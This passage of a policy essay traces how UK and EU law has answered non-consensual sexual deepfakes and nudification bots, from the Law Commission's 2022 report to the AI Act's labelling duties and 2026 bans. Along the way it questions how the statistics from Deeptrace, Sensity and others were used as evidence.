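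The 38 million figure also needs care because it counts visits to a website, and one person may visit many times or visit without making an image. The impact assessment also cites a report of "thousands of victims" of a single tool that removes clothing from images of women. Both claims apparently come from the HuffPost article. The assessment's next sentence calls the tool a website, so it is probably not the Telegram bot that Sensity studied, though readers who know Sensity's work might confuse the two.

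Hits on such a website are a rough measure of how many people want to make fake nudes. The Commission's most striking figure on fakes was therefore about making them, yet it recommended that making them should stay legal. Its proposals would apply only once somebody shared the result.

The Commission's recommendations were close to the 2021 proposals, with an added offence of installing equipment to take intimate images. More than 300 consultees had supported an offence that did not depend on motive. The base offence would carry up to six months in prison, and the more serious ones two or three years. Sharing would cover any way of making an image directly available to someone else, including sending a link.

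The impact assessment puts the cost of these reforms at about £26 million over ten years, mostly for prosecutions, prison places and legal costs, and gives no monetary value for the benefits. For this estimate, the Commission needed to know how many more cases would reach court, which it could not have worked out from Deeptrace's percentages. An estimate of how many people in England and Wales had been victims of deepfakes might have helped.

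### The argument over a creation offence

The Commission accepted that making a sexual deepfake of someone without consent violates their sexual autonomy, but it decided against an offence of making one. *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* (Allen, 2022) traces the Commission's reasons through the text. The Commission thought that making an image did not cause serious enough harm for the criminal law (paragraph 4.176) and that the harm "crystallises" when somebody shares it. It argued that a woman who never learns of a fake suffers little or no harm, whereas secretly photographing her violates her privacy in a more tangible way whether or not she knows (4.177). Because it saw so little harm in making alone, it concluded that an offence would interfere disproportionately with the maker's freedom of expression (4.215).

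Colette Allen, a legal commentator, objects that this contradicts another part of the report. The Commission recommended that prosecutors should not have to prove actual harm, because harm is subjective and hard to prove. Allen takes this to mean that the act itself is wrong, so making a deepfake is wrong too. I don't think this is a contradiction.

Drink-driving is a crime because it tends to cause harm, and a prosecutor doesn't have to show that a particular driver hurt anyone. The Commission could likewise hold that sharing intimate deepfakes is usually harmful but making them usually isn't.

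The Commission's position is harder to defend when deepfakes are compared with secret photography. A man who installs a hidden camera isn't excused because the woman doesn't know about it, so her ignorance of a fake can't by itself excuse the man who made it. The Commission then has to rely on the difference between exposing her real body and inventing one. McGlynn, who campaigned for a creation offence, rejects that difference and describes making sexual deepfakes as a new form of voyeurism, which most countries punish even if the images are never shared.

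Both critics also point out that once a file exists, its maker can share it on impulse or a hacker can steal it, so McGlynn regards the image itself as an implicit threat. Allen argues that when the Commission considered free expression, it weighed the maker's rights but gave too little attention to women who stop posting ordinary photos for fear of what someone will do with them. Other campaigners, including Vanessa Morse, head of the Centre to End All Sexual Exploitation, were also dissatisfied with the reforms, according to JURIST's *UK Law Commission recommends criminal reforms surrounding non-consensual sexual images* (2022).

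Sensity's Telegram investigation offers some support to both sides. Users had posted every image it counted, and they had many possible motives, few of which would have been easy to prove. The investigation is therefore strong evidence for the Commission's base offence, which does not depend on motive. England and Wales also do not need a creation offence to deal with blackmail, as Michigan arguably did, because the Commission's threat offence would apply even if the image did not exist.

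However, the bot made it far easier to target someone the user knew. It also weakens the idea that a man who makes a fake can keep it to himself, because an unknown developer's system had processed the woman's photo and produced the nude before the user saw it. It is unknown whether the developer kept copies, but the user could not guarantee that he didn't.

Sensity could not count the images that users never posted, or find out how many of those later leaked. The two sides would most need that leak rate, but they might still disagree if they had it, because Allen and McGlynn think making the image is wrong in itself, however few images leak.

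### From a sharing offence to a creation offence

In November 2022 the government confirmed that it would act on the Law Commission's recommendations. The Commission's summary of them included a ban on sharing "deepfakes" and "nudified" images without consent. Parliament put the sharing and threat offences into the Online Safety Act 2023, and over the next three years it went further than the Commission had advised.

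| Law | Conduct it covers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, section 33 | Disclosing a real private sexual image with intent to cause distress | Replaced by the 2023 offences |
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Sharing, or threatening to share, a real or fake intimate image | In force since 31 January 2024 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking someone else to create one | In force since February 2026 |
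| Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Making or supplying a nudification tool | Police guidance published October 2026 |

The 2023 Act closed both gaps in the old offence by covering fakes that look like photographs or films and by requiring no proof of motive for the base offence. In this it follows the Commission's scheme. The case for that scheme rested on the failings of the old law and on what victims had said, with the share of deepfakes that are pornographic serving at most as background.

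In April 2024 the Conservative government proposed making it an offence to create sexually explicit deepfakes, but only for people who acted for sexual gratification or to cause alarm, distress or humiliation. The bill containing the proposal fell when the prime minister called an election. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, then introduced a bill to criminalise making the images without consent, whatever the motive, and asking others to make them. McGlynn supported it, arguing that police are less likely to pursue a case when they have to prove a motive.

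Most of the figures McGlynn put to peers were newer than Sensity's. They included about 14 million visits a month to the largest site for sexual deepfakes and more than a million users in 52 Telegram groups. But McGlynn also cited the Home Security Heroes growth figure, which rests on Deeptrace's 2019 count, so that count was still part of the argument five years later, though not under Deeptrace's name. The visit and user figures are better evidence for a creation offence because they give some indication of how many people use these services, although neither shows how many images people made and kept.

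By March 2025 the government had accepted that creating intimate deepfakes should be an offence, but the terms of the offence were still disputed. SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025) reports that the House of Commons Women and Equalities Committee wanted the offence to depend on the victim's lack of consent, whatever the maker's motive. The Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law that June, took this approach. A man who makes a fake nude from a neighbour's photo now commits an offence in England and Wales even if he never shows it to anyone, unless he reasonably believed she consented or has a reasonable excuse.

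Ministers took another eight months to bring the offence into force. The committee's file, UK Parliament's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2024), contains a paper of 21 January 2026 on bringing the new offences into force and a minister's letter from the following week about X and its chatbot Grok. The timing suggests that the matter became urgent because people were making sexualised images with Grok, not because of any count of deepfake videos.

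### Nudification tools

The Commission's terms of reference had limited it to individual offenders and left the liability of platforms to the government. Much of what Sensity found on Telegram, including the paid features and the network of channels, therefore fell outside the review. These findings became more relevant when Parliament shifted its focus from users to suppliers.

The Women and Equalities Committee called for a ban on nudification apps in 2025, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* followed. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published on 15 October 2026, gives police guidance on the new offences. Its publication suggests that the government expected police to be using these powers soon, if they were not already, though guidance does not itself bring an offence into force.

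The Centre for Information Resilience's recent work on Telegram bots is better evidence for this measure than Sensity's report because it describes the services now operating. It also supports Sensity's main observation that these tools are used against private individuals. Some bots reward popular posts, which gives people who might have kept an image to themselves a reason to share it. The distinction between creating and sharing images is therefore less useful than it seemed in 2022.

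The same research describes the bots as built to survive takedowns, which makes enforcement difficult. Removing one may achieve little while its operator can launch another. Police would have to find the supplier to charge them, and Sensity never publicly identified the developer of the 2019 bot.

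## Use in the European Union: labelling synthetic media and criminalising abuse

In the EU, the European Commission proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt them. Their first response to deepfakes was labelling. Parliament asked the Commission for a labelling requirement in a resolution of February 2019. Deeptrace published its 2019 count of deepfakes eight months later, so the count can't have been the source of the idea.

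The company's figures do appear in *Tackling deepfakes in European policy* (van Huijstee, van Boheemen et al., 2021), a study commissioned by Parliament's technology panel. The study reviews the technology, its risks and the law, and draws on interviews with nine experts, including Patrini. It cites Sensity for the estimate that 90–95% of "all deepfakes" are non-consensual pornography, about 90% of it aimed at women. The footnote refers to Patrini's web post of October 2019, which gives 96%. The 90–95% range may have come from the interview with Patrini in January 2021, a month before the earliest known article to print it.

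Twenty-five pages later, the study uses the same footnote to support the claim that "over 95% of the applications of deepfake technologies" were pornographic. This contradicts the range and is much too broad, because the study also describes film dubbing, satire and camera filters as applications, most of which Deeptrace never tried to count. In October, *Fighting abusive deepfakes* (2021), from Parliament's European Science-Media Hub, gave the figure as 96% again. By then, Parliament's publications had given three versions of one finding within four months.

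Van Huijstee and colleagues also write that the Telegram bot had targeted over 100,000 women, although Sensity had counted images rather than women. They use all these figures to show that deepfakes harm women in particular. Their 35 policy options come in a later chapter, and none cites the company in a footnote.

The option closest to its findings is a ban on certain applications, such as non-consensual deepfake pornography. The study calls transparency obligations alone insufficient there, but warns that any ban could also deter legitimate expression. Another option is to compare existing offences across the EU and then extend national criminal law. Germany, for example, prohibited distributing a deepfake that violated someone's personal rights but not producing one. The argument for going beyond labels is that non-consensual pornography "can be damaging, even when labelled". As in the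 UK, this argument does not depend on the share of deepfakes that are pornographic.

### The transparency duty

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, three months before the study came out. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) describes two years of preparation, including work by a group of 52 experts and comments from more than 1,250 stakeholders on an earlier policy paper. It is unclear whether Deeptrace's figures influenced the labelling rule or Parliament's later amendments to it.

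The proposal required people who used AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it was artificial, but placed no matching duty on the companies that supplied the tools. Van Huijstee and colleagues objected that anonymous abusers would ignore such a rule, and suggested requiring suppliers to build labelling into their products. The final Act, adopted in 2024, has a similar requirement. This similarity does not prove influence, because others could easily have had the same idea.

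Article 50 of the Act now contains two separate duties for synthetic media:

| | Marking, Article 50(2) | Disclosure, Article 50(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market | Deployers, who use an AI system, unless the use is personal and non-professional |
| What they must do | Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format | Tell viewers that a deepfake is artificially generated or manipulated |
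| Main exceptions | Standard editing aids; systems that don't substantially alter the input; uses the law authorises for fighting crime | Uses the law authorises for fighting crime; evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work |
| Applies from | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 |

A 2026 amendment set the later date for existing systems, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Breaching either duty can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

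The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but it doesn't prescribe a particular kind of mark and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. The first draft of the code, from December 2025, proposed that providers combine several methods, such as metadata and an invisible watermark, because no single method was good enough. It also proposed a common icon for deployers. The Commission has also drafted guidelines on the duties themselves, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

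### A fake nude with an accurate label

Suppose a man sends a colleague's photo to a nudification service and posts the result in a group chat with the caption "made with AI". The service has added a machine-readable mark to the file, as Article 50 requires. He didn't have to write the caption, because the disclosure duty doesn't apply to personal use. Nobody in the chat believes the picture is real, but they are still looking at a sexual image of her that she never agreed to. Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* concludes that labelling does little to prevent people from generating such images and gives victims no redress.

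Deeptrace's 2019 count supports this conclusion. About 90% of the videos were on sites devoted to deepfake pornography, so most visitors must have known they were watching fakes. DeepNude's paid version stamped the word "fake" on its images. Labels would have changed very little for the women in this material. A lawmaker who uses the 96% figure to describe the problem therefore has a reason to prefer a remedy based on consent.

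However, the count can't show that deception is rare, because someone who wants to pass off a fake as real won't call it a deepfake.

Labelling is most useful against deception. Van Huijstee and colleagues imagine a fake video in which European health ministers admit to withholding vaccines. With a clear label, viewers would know at once that the scene never happened, and a machine-readable mark would let a platform add that label automatically. Without a mark, the platform has to rely on detection software, which often recognises only one kind of fake and can fail on compressed files. A woman depicted in a sexual deepfake could also use a mark to show her employer that the image is false, and investigators might learn from it which tool produced the image, though not necessarily who used it.

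Labelling is weak against determined deceivers, who can remove a mark or choose a tool that doesn't add one. A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a video is genuine, and a labelling law would not have settled the doubts about the Gabonese president's apparently genuine video. The study counts the attempted coup in Gabon among incidents linked to deepfake techniques, and describes the Malaysian sex tape as a deepfake, although nobody had established that it was one. It also cites an experiment in which warning people that political videos might be fake made them distrust real ones too, which is a reason to label individual fakes instead of issuing general warnings.

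### The directive on violence against women

Directive 2024/1385, adopted in May 2024, does make consent central. A directive tells member states what their own laws must achieve, and they have until 14 June 2027 to comply with this one. Article 5 requires them to criminalise three kinds of intentional conduct:

- making sexually explicit material of a person, or images of their intimate parts, accessible to the public online without their consent;
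- producing or altering material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then making it accessible to the public online without their consent;
- threatening to do either of these in order to coerce someone.

For the first two offences, the conduct must also be likely to cause the person serious harm. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove that harm occurred, but they do have to show more than a lack of consent. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison. The directive sets minimum rules, so member states can go further.

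Like the Law Commission's 2022 recommendations, that minimum covers sharing a fake but not making one and keeping it. It probably also excludes sending a fake to a single friend.

The man in the group chat might also escape liability. The provision on altered material refers to "sexually explicit activities", and only the provision that seems to be about real images mentions intimate parts. A court that reads the text strictly could decide that neither covers a fake picture of a woman standing naked. He might also argue that his caption puts the picture outside the directive, because the preamble describes deepfakes as material that would falsely appear authentic. A court may well reject both arguments as contrary to the directive's purpose, but national legislators could easily prevent them by mentioning fake nudes explicitly and stating that labels make no difference.

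The Telegram bot produced fake nudes, so Sensity's 2020 investigation of it was more relevant to this wording than the company's counts of videos. It is unclear whether anyone used Sensity's work in preparing the directive.

### The Italian inquiry

On 23 October 2020, three days after Sensity published its findings on the bot, Italy's data protection authority announced an investigation into Telegram. According to The Verge Today's *Italian authorities investigating telegram deepfake bot nudes* (2020), the authority planned to ask the company for information to check whether Telegram was complying with existing data protection rules. It warned that the program was so easy to use that anyone with a photo online was a potential victim.

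That warning fits Sensity's finding about private individuals, and the timing suggests that the report prompted the inquiry. But the direct claim that it did comes from Patrini, and the authority's quoted words do not mention Sensity. The inquiry is good evidence that the authority acted soon after the research, but somewhat weaker evidence that it acted because of the research.

Data protection law suits this kind of abuse better than labelling does. Van Huijstee and colleagues explain that under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a photo of an identifiable person is personal data, and someone who turns it into a deepfake will usually need that person's consent. Victims can also demand deletion, but they often can't find out whom to ask because the people responsible are anonymous. An authority that questions the platform can at least start with a company it can identify.

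### The ban on nudification systems

The EU has now also banned nudification systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, amendments meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The proposal did not include the ban, but Parliament pressed for one and negotiators agreed on it in May 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

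The ban is in Article 5 of the Act, which lists prohibited AI practices. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, explains that the new provisions prohibit placing the systems concerned on the market. They also cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Euronews' *Is EU legislation protecting you from AI deepfakes?* says the ban applies to individuals who use AI to make sexually abusive material, but the Act generally exempts purely personal use. The ban is therefore more likely to apply to someone who operates a bot than to someone who sends it a photo.

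A milder option was to classify such tools as high-risk. Van Huijstee and colleagues had listed this option for deepfake technology in general, and *Generative AI and deepfakes* proposes it for AI systems intended for sextortion. But a company may sell a high-risk system once it has met requirements such as risk assessment and human oversight. Those requirements make much less sense for a tool that people buy to abuse someone than for a useful product that might go wrong.

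Michael McNamara, one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the package, gave a reason that did not depend on statistics. He said in *AI Act*, a European Parliament press release on the vote, that the apps affect real people, "overwhelmingly women", and exist to humiliate and degrade them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the institutions added new prohibitions "in a very rushed way" and that the Commission had not provided a robust impact assessment for the package. Such an assessment could have compared Sensity's findings with newer ones.

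Euronews's coverage of the ban used a different percentage, the Home Security Heroes figure that 98% of deepfake videos are pornographic, and added that 94% of the targets are women. *How sexually explicit deepfakes undermine democracy and women's role in the EU* (Döll, 2024) had put the share of women and girls among targets at 99%, apparently from the same research. Euronews seems to have mixed up two findings, since 94% is the share of targets who work in entertainment.

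Much better evidence on nudification tools came from *Harassment as Infrastructure* (2026) by AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. It analysed 2.8 million messages posted over six weeks in 16 Telegram groups and channels in Italy and Spain, and found nearly 25,000 users involved in spreading or selling intimate images without consent. Sellers charged €20 to €50 for one-off access or €5 a month. Seventy-two per cent of the Spanish content also appeared in Italian groups, which is a good argument for acting at EU level.

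AI Forensics found that nudification bots were among the services users most often sought and advertised. The victims were mostly women, including influencers and the partners, former partners and acquaintances of the men who posted them. AI Forensics drew on users' posts, which often named the victim and are firmer evidence than the poll behind Sensity's figure for private individuals.

The study still can't show how common this abuse is, because it sampled groups where the abuse was already happening. It also doesn't establish how many of the images were fake. The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives* reports that the word "bot" appeared 16,232 times, but that is well under 1% of the messages, and some of those bots may have done things other than make fake images.

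AI Forensics published its findings on 8 April 2026. Euronews (2026) noted that day that members of Parliament had already backed a ban, so the idea did not come from the study, though the study could have strengthened their position in the final negotiations.

It is more useful for judging whether the ban will work. The researchers told the news agency AFP that all the groups were still active when they wrote their report (The Star, *Researchers unmask trade in nude images on Telegram*, 2026). They want the Commission to designate Telegram a "very large online platform", which would bring stricter supervision under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Two weeks later, AI Forensics and more than 80 other organisations repeated that demand in *Networks of Abuse, No Accountability* (2026) and asked the Commission to ban nudification bots on Telegram specifically. A ban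 on supplying these systems is hard to enforce against an anonymous developer, but Telegram can remove the bots and the channels that advertise them.
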